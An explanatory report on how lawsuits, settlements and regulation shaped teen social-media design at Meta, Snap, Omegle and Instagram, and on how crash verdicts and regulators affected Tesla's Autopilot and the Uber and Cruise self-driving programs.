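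The penalty is so large because of how the state counts violations. In September a jury found about 43.9 million of them. At the maximum of $5,000 each, Meta would have owed $219.5 billion, so Judge Francis Mathew reduced the penalty to about $570 per violation. Meta had asked for no more than $3.45 billion, and the state had wanted at least $35 billion. The judge relied on 26 deceptive statements made over more than 11 years and found that Facebook continued to make such promises after its employees had warned that it couldn't keep them.

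Meta says it will appeal. The state's attorney general told reporters that could take three or four years. Interest of 15 percent a year adds about $10.3 million a day, so an appeal that failed after four years would add roughly $15 billion to what Meta owes. The award could also shrink. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, was surprised by its size and calculated that it came to about $12,000 for each person in New Mexico.

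So far the $25 billion hasn't required Meta to change anything. The state also wants an independent monitor, but the judge postponed that decision. New Mexico's lawyers had argued that Meta would change only if a penalty moved its share price, so they were relying on deterrence. Meta complained that the state's approach "makes it all but impossible to do business" there, but as of October it had not announced a plan to withdraw any product. A withdrawal would resemble Sony's decision to keep its robot dog out of Illinois.

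### Private cases that ended before a verdict

After K.G.M.'s victory, no other teenager's case in Los Angeles had reached a verdict by early November. The next two teenagers chosen for trial either settled with the companies or dropped their claims. The first school district chosen for trial also settled with all of the companies, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

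A second trial was due to test the claims of two young women, S.J. and K.D.B., against YouTube, TikTok, Meta and Snap. Both said they had started watching YouTube as early as age three and using the other companies' apps at about nine. They blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for compulsive habits. TikTok and YouTube settled first. Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. on October 30, two days after jury selection began. Snap, the last defendant, settled with both by November 2 (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026).

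The parties announced no terms, and private settlements are often confidential. The plaintiffs presumably received money. A company could also have promised to change its app, but that seems unlikely, because it could hardly redesign a feature for one plaintiff, and a change for everyone would be visible.

These settlements also defeat much of the purpose of a bellwether trial, because only the lawyers involved know what Meta paid S.J. and K.D.B. A company can take advantage of this by settling the cases it is most likely to lose and letting the plaintiffs' weaker cases go to trial.

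### Why Meta accepted design changes

Meta hasn't explained why it settled with the states when it did. James Steyer, the founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, told Bansal and Hendrix that the company had faced damaging evidence at trial and a bill in California's legislature. He called the settlement "proof that the prospect of paying real money works." Steyer is an advocate and had no inside view of the negotiations, but the money at stake does seem to have influenced Meta's decision.

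New Mexico's two child safety awards against Meta total $942 million, or about $450 per resident. The states and territories in the main settlement have roughly 285 million residents, and Meta guaranteed them about $42 per resident and will pay at most $60. If they had all won as much per resident as New Mexico, Meta would have owed more than $125 billion. The comparison is crude because other states have different laws and Meta may still reduce what it owes New Mexico. But it suggests that Meta settled for roughly a tenth as much per resident as it had just lost in the one state that took such a case to judgment.

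The states got a night block from Meta and S.J. did not, although both complained about Meta's apps in the same few months. The reason is probably that a judge could have ordered Meta to change its apps in the states' case, as one had just done in New Mexico, while an ordinary injury suit leads to damages. Attorneys general and private lawyers also have different incentives. An attorney general who settled only for money would face awkward questions from parents, whereas a private lawyer is usually paid a share of the money, which a redesign doesn't increase.

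It is harder to say whether New Mexico's order itself pushed Meta to settle less than three weeks later. Meta and the states had been negotiating for more than two years, so they may have agreed on many terms before August. The settlement's limit of two hours a day is also lower than New Mexico's average of three, which is strange if Meta was mainly trying to avoid stricter court orders. But Meta also got the exemption for long videos, the early end date and the clause about rivals, which a judge might not have granted.

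James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thought Meta was trying to push the whole industry toward strict age checks and controls on children's use, and to stop its own losses from lawsuits. He expected the first aim might succeed but the second would not, because the private suits continue. A single agreement also spares Meta from building a different version of Instagram for each state that wins in court.

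On the public evidence, the prospect of executives testifying is the weakest of the explanations. The settlement cut short a trial that was due to last through October, and Arturo Béjar, a former leader of child safety work at Meta, had already testified against the company. But settling with the states didn't keep Meta's leaders away from juries. Plaintiffs in the remaining suits can seek their testimony, and the jury in New Mexico's privacy case heard from Mark Zuckerberg by video only weeks later. The private settlements on the eve of trial could be explained by a wish to avoid publicity, or to avoid a second verdict like K.G.M.'s.

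Most likely, the threat of large awards led Meta to settle, and the court's power to order changes made product design part of the negotiations. That is discouraging for anyone hoping that private injury suits will lead companies to redesign their products. The private suits may still have helped indirectly, because K.G.M.'s verdict showed that a jury would blame an app's maker for one person's illness.

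### The objection about speech

Civil-liberties groups object that these cases restrict what people can say and read. EFF called the settlement a bad deal for all internet users. It objects mainly that adults must also go through age checks, which threaten their anonymity and give them nothing in return. For example, someone who writes about an abusive partner on Instagram under a false name has reason to worry about any system that analyzes who they are.

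The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office says the age-check system won't require users to submit government identification. Meta must also delete data it collects only for age checks within a "reasonable" time, which the agreement doesn't define. Meta could probably confirm that many users are adults from information it already has, such as the age of their accounts. This approach addresses the worry about identity cards better than the worry about surveillance, since estimating age from behavior requires monitoring what users do. The privacy group EPIC welcomed the pressure on Meta but thought the deal did too little about data, and it called for more action against the company's "abusive underlying data practices" (*Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms*, 2026).

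EFF's second complaint concerns the settlement's content terms, which commit Meta to keep enforcing its rules on what teenagers can see and let the states take it to court if it doesn't. EFF says Meta has used those rules to remove information about abortion medication and has applied its nudity rules inconsistently to posts about breast cancer. An attorney general who opposes abortion could press Meta to interpret the rules broadly for teenagers. Meta wrote the rules, so the states didn't impose new categories of forbidden speech. But Meta could previously relax its rules whenever it liked, and for the next ten years it may have to defend doing so.

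The objection is weaker against the other terms. Muting a notification at 2 a.m. or hiding the number of likes doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Massachusetts's high court made a similar point when it let the state's claims proceed, though it was interpreting Section 230, not the constitutional protection of speech. In August 2026 a federal judge went further, ruling in a case about a California law that algorithmic feeds for minors are not protected speech. The objection is stronger against the night block, because it keeps teenagers from reading or posting anything outside their messages for six hours. EFF points out that some teenagers use social media for research or activism, and that some have jobs and can't choose their hours.

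Meta also calls the $25 billion penalty "a tax on speech." That argument seems weaker than EFF's, because the case concerned what Meta told customers about its own product, and American law gives misleading commercial statements little protection. Meta's claim that the penalty is excessive has a better chance of succeeding.

Such verdicts may also hurt small platforms more than large ones. Meta can afford to build age checks and defend itself for years. A small video site with autoplay and a recommendation system could go out of business defending a single suit, even one it would have won. The verdict for K.G.M. doesn't bind other courts, but it may encourage lawyers to bring similar claims elsewhere.

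The settlement itself should do little of this damage. It binds only Meta, and its definition of a rival excludes apps without millions of teenage users. Lawyers also have little reason to sue a company that couldn't pay much. But a plaintiff with a serious injury could still sue a small platform, and if courts come to treat infinite scroll as negligent, the platform's lawyers may advise it to drop the feature. Whether that would be a loss depends on how harmful infinite scroll is, and the settlements left that question for another trial.

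## What social media companies changed before any verdict, and whether it worked

Social media companies had been changing their products for years before a jury first ruled against one of them in 2026. Some changed the features that people were suing over, but they almost never gave a lawsuit as the reason. The best-known examples are Snap's removal of a filter, the closure of the chat site Omegle and Instagram's new accounts for teenagers. Lawsuits clearly influenced the decision at Omegle and probably at Snap, while at Instagram they were one pressure among several.

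### Snapchat's speed filter

In 2013 Snap introduced a Snapchat filter that showed how fast the user was moving. Safety groups warned that it encouraged reckless driving, and families of people hurt or killed in crashes sued, but Snap kept defending it (NPR, 2021). In one of those crashes, in May 2017, the filter recorded a speed of 123 miles an hour. The parents of two boys who died in that crash sued Snap, and a trial court dismissed the case under Section 230.

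On May 4, 2021, the Ninth Circuit revived *Lemmon v. Snap*, holding that Section 230 did not protect Snap from a claim that it had designed its own app negligently (Wardlaw, 2021). About six weeks later, Snap announced that it was removing the app's speed filter.

Snap did not link the removal to the ruling. A spokesperson said the filter was "barely used by Snapchatters," according to Star 106's *Snapchat removes 'Speed Filter'*. That same week, Snap asked the trial court to dismiss the case, arguing that the filter had not caused the crash (Elite Daily, 2021).

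The timing still makes the lawsuit the most likely reason Snap removed the filter. Snap had kept it through eight years of warnings and several suits, and removed it only after losing the defense that had initially gotten this suit dismissed. Snap's explanation that few people used the filter is compatible with this, since a little-used filter isn't worth a lawsuit.

Snap also gave up the filter while it still had a good chance of winning. Goldman (2021), in *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, expected the parents to lose, and thought Section 230 would still block most design claims because most alleged defects involve other users' posts. So a company may drop a feature as soon as it loses immunity, years before any jury decides whether the feature was dangerous. But Snap lost almost nothing by removing the filter, so this case is a poor guide to what a company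 would do about autoplay or infinite scroll.

### Omegle

Omegle paired strangers at random for text and video chats. Leif K-Brooks founded it in 2009 and closed it in November 2023. Two years earlier, a woman known in court as A.M. had sued the site, claiming that it was defective and negligently designed and that it had paired her at age 11 with a man who coerced her into sending sexual images. The court rejected Omegle's argument that Section 230 protected it, and the site closed days after the two sides told the judge they had agreed to settle, according to MediaPost's *Video Chat Site Omegle Shuts Down Due To Sex Abuse Suit*.

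In the first version of his farewell message, K-Brooks complained of "attacks," called the site "no longer sustainable, financially nor psychologically," and didn't mention A.M. A week later he added a sentence thanking A.M. "for opening my eyes to the human cost of Omegle," as Lawfare reported. A.M.'s law firm, C.A. Goldberg, says it required the site's permanent closure as a term of the settlement.

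The link to the lawsuit is therefore much stronger at Omegle than at Snap, although Omegle had other troubles. Tubefilter's *Omegle shuts down after settling $22 million child sex abuse lawsuit* (2023) cites a BBC count of more than 50 legal cases in two years that mentioned the site. Omegle filed for bankruptcy a month after closing. It might have failed within a year or two anyway, but the settlement set the closing date and ruled out a return.

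This private injury suit achieved more than any private suit against Meta is known to have, partly because a settlement can include more than money. Omegle also had no separate feature to switch off, because pairing strangers at random was the whole product. If a company is close to bankruptcy, a plaintiff gives up little by asking it to close instead of asking for more money. The last two reasons don't apply to a company like Meta, which has several profitable products and can pay.

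Omegle might have won some of its other cases. After the site had shut down, a federal appeals court ruled for Omegle in a separate suit by another child's parents, because they had not plausibly alleged that the site knew about the trafficking (ABA Journal's *Tween's parents can't sue video chat service*).

### Instagram's Teen Accounts

Attorneys general from 42 states, 33 of them in a joint federal case, sued Meta in October 2023, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. Eleven months later, Instagram announced that it would move all teenagers into Teen Accounts, which are private by default and have the strictest settings for messages and sensitive content. The accounts mute notifications at night and remind teenagers to leave the app after 60 minutes. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

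The suits are only one possible cause. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) points out that Meta made the announcement just before a House hearing on the Kids Online Safety Act, which Meta had lobbied against. The bill would have made social media companies responsible for designing their products to avoid serious harm to minors. Britain had also passed its Online Safety Act in 2023, and the European Union's Digital Services Act took full effect in 2024. Judge Gonzalez Rogers did not rule on the states' claims until October 2024, a month after the announcement, so Meta was not reacting to a defeat in that case.

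An internal Meta document suggests that the company had mainly parents in mind when it introduced tools such as Teen Accounts. It described them as part of a "public affairs strategy to improve parental alignment." Judge Gonzalez Rogers cited the document in the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sent the states' case to trial.

According to a court filing against Meta quoted by The Western Journal, the company determined in 2020 that making teenagers' accounts private by default would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day. It also determined that it could lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year, and an employee warned of "a potentially untenable problem with engagement and growth." Meta made the change four years later despite that risk. The lawsuits probably contributed to the decision, as did legislators and angry parents, but no public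 evidence separates their effects.

### 128 changes at four companies

In *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (2024), Steve Wood, a former regulator, made a broader attempt to find out why companies make such changes. He searched the websites of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap for changes since 2017 that were meant to improve children's privacy or safety, counting each change separately when one press release announced several. He found 128: 61 by Meta, 31 by TikTok, 25 by Google and 11 by Snap.

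| Type of change | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Default protection | 63 | Private accounts for teenagers |
| Tool that a user has to turn on | 37 | Parental controls |
| Information | 21 | Screen-time reminders |
| Support | 7 | Ways to report a problem |

Companies made 42 changes in 2021, a third of the total and more than in any other year. Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, which emphasizes protective default settings for children, took full effect that September. Defaults made up 25 of that year's changes, or 60 percent, compared with 44 percent in the other years combined. The number of changes rose again in 2023, when Britain passed the Online Safety Act and parts of the European law began to apply.

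This pattern fits the new laws better than the American lawsuits. The federal litigation over teenagers and social media started only in 2022, so it can't easily explain a peak in 2021. Bad publicity is a more plausible alternative, because a former Facebook employee leaked internal research about teenagers that autumn. But Wood points to default settings that companies changed that summer, ahead of the code's deadline and before the leak.

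Wood thought it "reasonable to conclude" that regulation was driving the changes. That seems right for 2021, although the evidence is mostly the timing of the changes and their match with the code. The study had no comparison group and did not test whether lawsuits mattered. Only five of the announcements mentioned any legislation, and none of the five mentioned the British code. Wood also asked 50 companies what they had changed, but only eight replied.

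The total is weak evidence of how much safer the apps became, because a redesign of every teenager's account and a new reminder each count as one change. Meta's large share may also partly reflect how often it issues press releases. A follow-up, the 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026), counted another 108 changes at 70 services between 2024 and 2026. It also found that some major platforms had moved away from default protections toward tools that children or parents have to operate. 5Rights campaigns for stronger regulation, but this finding counts against the laws it supports.

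### Testing the safety tools

In 2025 researchers and advocates tested whether Instagram's safety tools worked. Arturo Béjar, the former Meta safety leader, ran a first round in March. In June and July, Béjar and a research group from New York University and Northeastern University repeated the tests. They created accounts for fictional teenagers, parents and ill-intentioned adults, then tested 47 of the 53 items on Meta's public list of safety tools. They left out four that weren't mainly about safety and two for methodological reasons.

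They judged 30 of the 47 tools, or 64 percent, to be ineffective or no longer available. Another nine reduced harm but had notable limitations, and only eight worked as advertised without limitations. The failures included central Teen Accounts tools, such as sensitive-content controls and time-management tools.

The headline figure combines different kinds of failure. Meta's list consisted of tools announced in press releases, some of which no longer existed. A discontinued tool therefore counted against Meta even if the company had since replaced it with something better. It is fair to criticize Meta for still advertising discontinued tools, but their absence doesn't show that its current tools are broken.

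The people behind the report also had a stake in the result. Béjar has testified against Meta, and Fairplay and the bereaved parents who wrote the foreword want Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act. The university group took no position on legislation. Meta called the findings "misleading" and "dangerously speculative," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta defends its child safety efforts* (2026).

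Meta reports that 97 percent of users aged 13 to 15 have stayed within the Teen Accounts restrictions. This shows that the defaults last, but those users can't leave the restrictions without a parent's permission. The figure also doesn't measure whether the restrictions keep out strangers or harmful posts.

The Cybersafety Research Center, a joint project of the same two universities, ran a wider test between December 2025 and June 2026. The nonprofit Heat Initiative supported the work (i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* (2026)). The researchers tried 86 features on four platforms, and 51 failed. The failure rates below come from Duffy's CNN report, *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working*.

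| Platform | Features tested | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 11 | 73 percent |
| Instagram | 29 | 66 percent |
| YouTube | 22 | 55 percent |
| TikTok | 24 | 50 percent |

These rates imply 19 failures at Instagram and 51 in total. A chart in Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test* shows 20 at Instagram and fewer at YouTube than the rates imply, and its numbers add up to 50. By either count, about two-thirds of Instagram's features failed.

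That is close to the 2025 result, but the two tests differ too much to show a trend. The second test left out parental controls and counted a working tool as a failure if a child would be unlikely to find it. Eight of the 51 failures were of that kind, 34 were features that were broken or easy to get around, and nine were features the researchers could not trigger.

Meta called the 2026 report "fundamentally flawed," and some of its objections have merit. The researchers posted bullying comments between teenage accounts and never saw the promised prompt to reconsider. Meta replied that the prompt isn't meant to appear when two users follow each other. That may explain the result, but this exemption leaves out a lot of bullying, since teenagers often bully people they know.

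Other disputes concern what Meta had promised. Instagram stops adults from starting private conversations with teenagers who don't follow them, but if a teenager writes first, the adult can reply without restriction or warning. The researchers considered the protection compromised, while Meta said a teenager who writes first wants to connect. A parent could reasonably accept either view for a 17-year-old, but Meta's is harder to accept for a 13-year-old.

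Meta also says that teenagers with the new accounts see less sensitive content, get less unwanted contact and spend less time on Instagram at night. It has data that could prove this. If this is true, it matters more than either test, because the researchers checked whether tools worked, not whether teenagers were better off.

Safe default settings did well in the 2026 test, and Laura Edelson, the Northeastern computer scientist who led it, named them as its main lesson. One of Instagram's successes was making teenagers' accounts private by default. Only a third of the tools meant to curb compulsive use succeeded. Instagram, YouTube and TikTok all let users "snooze" the reminder to take a break, although Meta and YouTube say children can't dismiss a limit their parent has set.

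Ashley Shea, who studies social media at Cornell, sees a similar imbalance at Meta. She credits the company with important steps against cyberbullies and sexual predators but has not seen the same effort against designs that capture attention. Blocking predators costs Meta little, but the company loses advertising revenue when teenagers spend less time on its apps.

Regulation hasn't fixed the problem either. Ofcom, Britain's regulator, concluded in *Tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026) that services had not yet made changes on the scale required. Regulation seems to have produced more changes than lawsuits did, but many of those changes may not work well.

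### What Meta's staff proposed

The lawsuits also revealed documents about changes that Meta considered but did not make. Many of these documents appear in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief of more than 200 pages by lawyers for school districts. The lawyers wrote it to persuade a judge to let their case go to trial, and chose passages that would help them. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025) quotes Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, as saying the allegations relied on "cherrypicked quotes and misinformed opinions."

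Judge Gonzalez Rogers quoted some of the same messages in June 2026, when she refused to end the states' case before trial. At that stage she had to read the evidence in the states' favor, so her order doesn't settle what the messages prove. The messages are probably genuine. But in a company with thousands of employees, somebody will have written something alarming about almost any product, and nobody outside the case can tell how typical these messages are.

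In late 2019, a senior researcher at Instagram wrote that "our product exploits weaknesses in the human psychology" to increase engagement. The researcher recommended warning people about the app's effects on their brains and giving them more control over their experience. Meta did not issue the warning, according to the districts' brief.

The lawyers also say that Meta blocked tests of safety features because the features might have hurt growth, and for the same reason spent years delaying efforts to keep predators away from minors. They say that Mark Zuckerberg rejected or ignored requests from Nick Clegg, then the head of public policy, for more child safety funding. Stone disputed these claims and called Meta's safety work "broadly effective."

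Meta built tools to help people spend less time on its apps, but some of its staff seem to have doubted that they worked. One internal document suggested that products such as Take a Break "served as proof points but weren't effective at reducing behaviors." Béjar testified in August 2026 that the tool was "designed to fail," because users had to turn it on and very few did. Meta's lawyer told the jury that its time-management tools showed how the company had evolved.

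In the passages that the lawyers chose, growth and engagement are the usual reasons for rejecting a proposal, and legal risk is hardly mentioned. Executives may seldom have thought about it, since most of these decisions date from before 2022, when Section 230 still seemed likely to defeat any suit over an app's design. But a company can usually withhold its lawyers' advice from the other side, so discussions of legal risk would often be missing from the record even if they were common.

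### Research that Meta stopped or didn't publish

Late in 2019, Meta's researchers designed an experiment called Project Mercury with the survey company Nielsen. They planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and to compare them with people who kept using the apps as usual. Random assignment can show whether the apps cause unhappiness or unhappy people use them more.

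In pilot tests, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then stopped the project and said internally that negative media coverage of the company had biased the participants. Stone later said Meta had stopped the study because its method was flawed.

The objection has some merit, because people know when they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that it is harmful may expect to feel better without it. But Clegg asked at the time whether this could explain the whole effect, and a colleague wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Meta could have tried to measure the bias, for instance by comparing participants who had followed the coverage with those who hadn't, but no such attempt appears in the brief.

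The pilot result also concerned Facebook, not Instagram, so it is narrower than some reports made it seem. Reuters corrected Horwitz's article to remove Instagram from its description of the study. The result wasn't a complete surprise either, since an internal Meta paper from December 2020 cited an experiment in which a month away from Facebook had improved people's well-being.

One employee worried about how it would look if Meta kept bad results to itself and they leaked, and compared the company to tobacco firms "doing research and knowing cigs were bad." The published messages are about leaks and reputation, not damages, and Meta stopped the project about two years before the federal litigation over teenagers began. This evidence gives little support to the idea that Meta stopped the study for fear of lawsuits, though economic theory predicts that liability can make it profitable for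 a company not to learn about harms.

The 2021 leak gave Meta's researchers another reason to be careful. Afterward, Meta released annotated versions of their presentations that played down the findings. One researcher wrote, "They're absolutely throwing us under the bus and making us sound incompetent."

Even so, Meta kept studying the problem. In 2022 it surveyed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians, and 85 percent of those in the United States agreed that social media can be addictive. In 2023 it began following 4,000 American teenagers through a school year and surveyed another 30,000 teenagers in 12 countries. Nearly 40 percent of those in the 12-country survey reported low attentiveness on Instagram, which roughly means they used it out of habit or without intending to. The districts' lawyers say Meta never disclosed the results of either 2023 study.

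Both studies took place while the federal litigation was pending, so the suits did not stop Meta from learning about its products. The suits may have slowed that research, since the school-year study began only after the "resolution of a senior leadership-level legal escalation," according to an internal document. In September 2025, former employees told a Senate subcommittee that Meta had suppressed other research, which showed that preteens using its virtual reality products encountered child predators. Stone called the allegations "nonsense," according to Tech360.tv.

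Lawsuits can also undo some of this secrecy. In *Meta heads to court in a landmark trial about kids* (Ruwitch, 2026), the Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom said the litigation could "substantially change what the public knows" whoever won. Parents can now read about studies that Meta had kept private for years. But Meta's staff know that lawyers and reporters may read their work. When colleagues shortened the name of the school-year study to MYST, one employee objected that the "cute acronym" would make the study sound more interesting if it leaked.

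## Driver-assistance systems and robotaxis after crashes and verdicts

Lawsuits over crashes blamed on driving software are closer to ordinary product liability cases than the suits over Instagram are, because the injuries are physical and Section 230 offers no defense. A driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver remains responsible, and a company can sell one without a permit. A robotaxi drives itself, and in California its operator needs permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

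### The Miami verdict against Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). His car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

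Her family and Angulo sued Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, as the first of its kind in which the victim was a third party outside the Tesla. In economic theory, liability matters most when the victim isn't a customer. Tesla argued that McGee was to blame. Judge Beth Bloom let the main design claims go to a jury, partly because drivers could turn Autopilot on where it was not designed to work, including the two-lane street where McGee crashed.

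The plaintiffs said the car should have had three more features, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists in the course of arguing against them:

- geofencing, which would have blocked Autopilot on that road
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

They also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. These claims did not imply that Tesla should never have released Autopilot, though geofencing would have made it unavailable on many ordinary roads.

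In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) divides that share into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, all against Tesla, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

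Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial. Refusing was an expensive mistake in hindsight, but the offer was about a quarter of the $243 million verdict. Legal fees aside, a trial was the cheaper choice if Tesla put its chance of losing that much below one in four. Tesla had some reason for confidence because it had won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023. Those wins also suggest that the threat of a verdict probably did little to deter Tesla before 2025.

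### The arguments on appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the case as pending in August, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

The Chamber and three other business groups argue in their brief that the three missing features were not industry custom in 2019 and that buyers would not have expected them. Florida law judges a design by what was technically possible when the company made the product. The groups add that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. They also argue that braking for off-road hazards could have made cars stop for threats that weren't there and caused other crashes.

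The point about phantom braking seems right, since every automatic braking system has to balance missed hazards against false alarms. The argument about custom is weaker for the other two features. General Motors had sold Super Cruise since 2017, a system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver's face. So a carmaker could build both features before 2019, even if most did not.

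Causation is a harder problem for the plaintiffs. If geofencing had switched Autopilot off, McGee would still have been in a fast car with his foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs' case depends on the claim that he would have watched the road if he hadn't trusted Autopilot. That is plausible, and the jury found Tesla partly responsible, but nobody can check whether he would have.

Tesla's supporters also attack the punitive award. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. This isn't a strong objection, because a company can behave badly even if it causes less than half of the harm. The Chamber argues more specifically that Florida law rules out punitive damages against a maker whose product met all the industry's standards.

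The award could shrink even if Tesla loses the rest of the appeal. Before the trial, the two sides agreed to limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, but they disagree about which compensatory damages count. Tesla counts only its own share, which would limit punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. (Michigan Public (2025) gives Tesla's total as $172 million, probably because of rounding.) The plaintiffs count the full $129 million, which would raise the limit to $387 million and leave the $200 million punitive award intact.

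State attorneys general won the changes to Instagram, but three have sided with Tesla in this case. Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

### What Tesla changed, and for whom

Tesla has changed Autopilot and its marketing considerably since the 2019 crash. Most of the changes came before the verdict.

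| Change | Date | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Camera in the cabin begins checking the driver's attention | 2021 | Crash investigators' advice and public criticism |
| Stronger alerts, and a temporary lockout for inattentive drivers | December 2023 | Federal recall |
| "Full Self-Driving" gains the label "Supervised" | Spring 2024 | Probably California's case over marketing |
| Tesla stops using the name Autopilot in California marketing | By February 2026 | California's threat to suspend sales |

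The camera was one of the three features the plaintiffs wanted. Tesla began using it to monitor drivers four years before the jury ruled, so the verdict can't have caused the change. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, investigates crashes but can't order changes. In 2017, after a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash in Florida, it recommended better monitoring and limiting driver-assistance systems to the roads they were designed for.

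The recall covered about two million cars, nearly every Tesla in the United States. It followed an investigation that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for car safety, opened in August 2021 after Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but issued the update. The update added checks when a driver used Autopilot off the highway but did not block Autopilot there, as geofencing would have. Because crashes had continued, NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the update had worked.

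Tesla dropped the name "Autopilot" from its California marketing under pressure from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In July 2022 the DMV formally accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving." In December 2025, after an administrative judge had found the marketing deceptive, the DMV threatened to suspend Tesla's license to sell cars in the state but gave it time to comply. In January 2026 Tesla stopped including Autopilot as standard equipment on new cars in the United States and Canada. In February the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using the name in its California marketing and that it would not suspend the license.

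The DMV's case is a better explanation than the verdict for Tesla's decision to drop the name, because the DMV threatened action over that exact word and set a deadline. But Tesla also had a commercial motive for dropping the standard feature. Buyers who want the car to steer itself now have to subscribe to Full Self-Driving, and Elon Musk's pay package depends partly on the number of subscribers.

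Private plaintiffs had challenged the same marketing in a consumer class action and got much less. In the fall of 2026 the Ninth Circuit "dismantled" the class, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*, leaving individual owners with claims that may be too small for a lawyer to take.

The Miami verdict's clearest effect was on other lawsuits. The next month, September 2025, Tesla settled two California suits over crashes in 2019, including one that killed fifteen-year-old Jovani Maldonado. The loss presumably made another trial look riskier, but Tesla had also settled cases before the verdict. In April 2024, for instance, it settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died when his car hit a highway barrier. The terms of these settlements are confidential, and they led to no visible change in the software.

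One later change went in the opposite direction. In December 2025, four months after a jury partly blamed Tesla for a crash involving a driver distracted by a phone, Musk said that the newest version of Full Self-Driving would let drivers text in some traffic conditions. Full Self-Driving is a newer system than the one in McGee's car, and Tesla may believe it is safe enough to allow texting. Still, the change suggests that Tesla did not take the verdict as a warning about distracted drivers.

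The Chamber predicts that upholding the verdict will lead manufacturers to abandon new safety technology. Tesla's behavior so far doesn't support this, because the company has been moving customers from its simpler system to its more ambitious one. The prediction could still come true at a smaller carmaker, or at Tesla if the Eleventh Circuit upholds the whole award and dozens of similar cases reach juries.

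### How Uber's and Cruise's programs stopped

Uber and Cruise each stopped running self-driving cars after one of its cars seriously hurt a pedestrian, and no court was involved either time.

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road. The employee behind the wheel had been looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but was not designed to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

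Uber halted testing in all four of its test cities within a day of the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its testing there eight days after the crash, which prevented a quick return. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter before the end of the month, while its cars were still off the road, and the settlement did not visibly affect when they came back. Uber returned to public roads in Pittsburgh that December, after Pennsylvania gave permission, with lower speeds and two employees in each car.

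The nine-month halt delayed Uber's self-driving program but didn't end it. Uber's partners Toyota, the parts maker Denso and the investor SoftBank still put $1 billion into the self-driving unit in April 2019. In December 2020, Uber transferred the unit to a rival, Aurora, and invested $400 million in that company. By then the pandemic had hurt Uber's main business, and Uber was under pressure to stop losing money.

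Cruise, mostly owned by General Motors, was already carrying paying passengers in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman there and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days later. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, since officials had not at first learned about the dragging. Cruise lost both its permit for commercial service and its permit to test without a driver, according to a paper by the California State Assembly.

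Two days after the suspension, Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country, including in states that had not acted against it. Its chief executive resigned in November. Cruise resumed some tests with human drivers in 2024, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it. General Motors blamed growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand.

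The regulator took Cruise's cars off the road in California, and General Motors, its owner, ended the program 14 months after the crash. The suspension probably contributed to that decision, because it made Cruise lose its lead in San Francisco while Waymo kept expanding. The injured woman settled for between $8 million and $12 million, according to press reports, about a thousandth of what General Motors had spent on Cruise.

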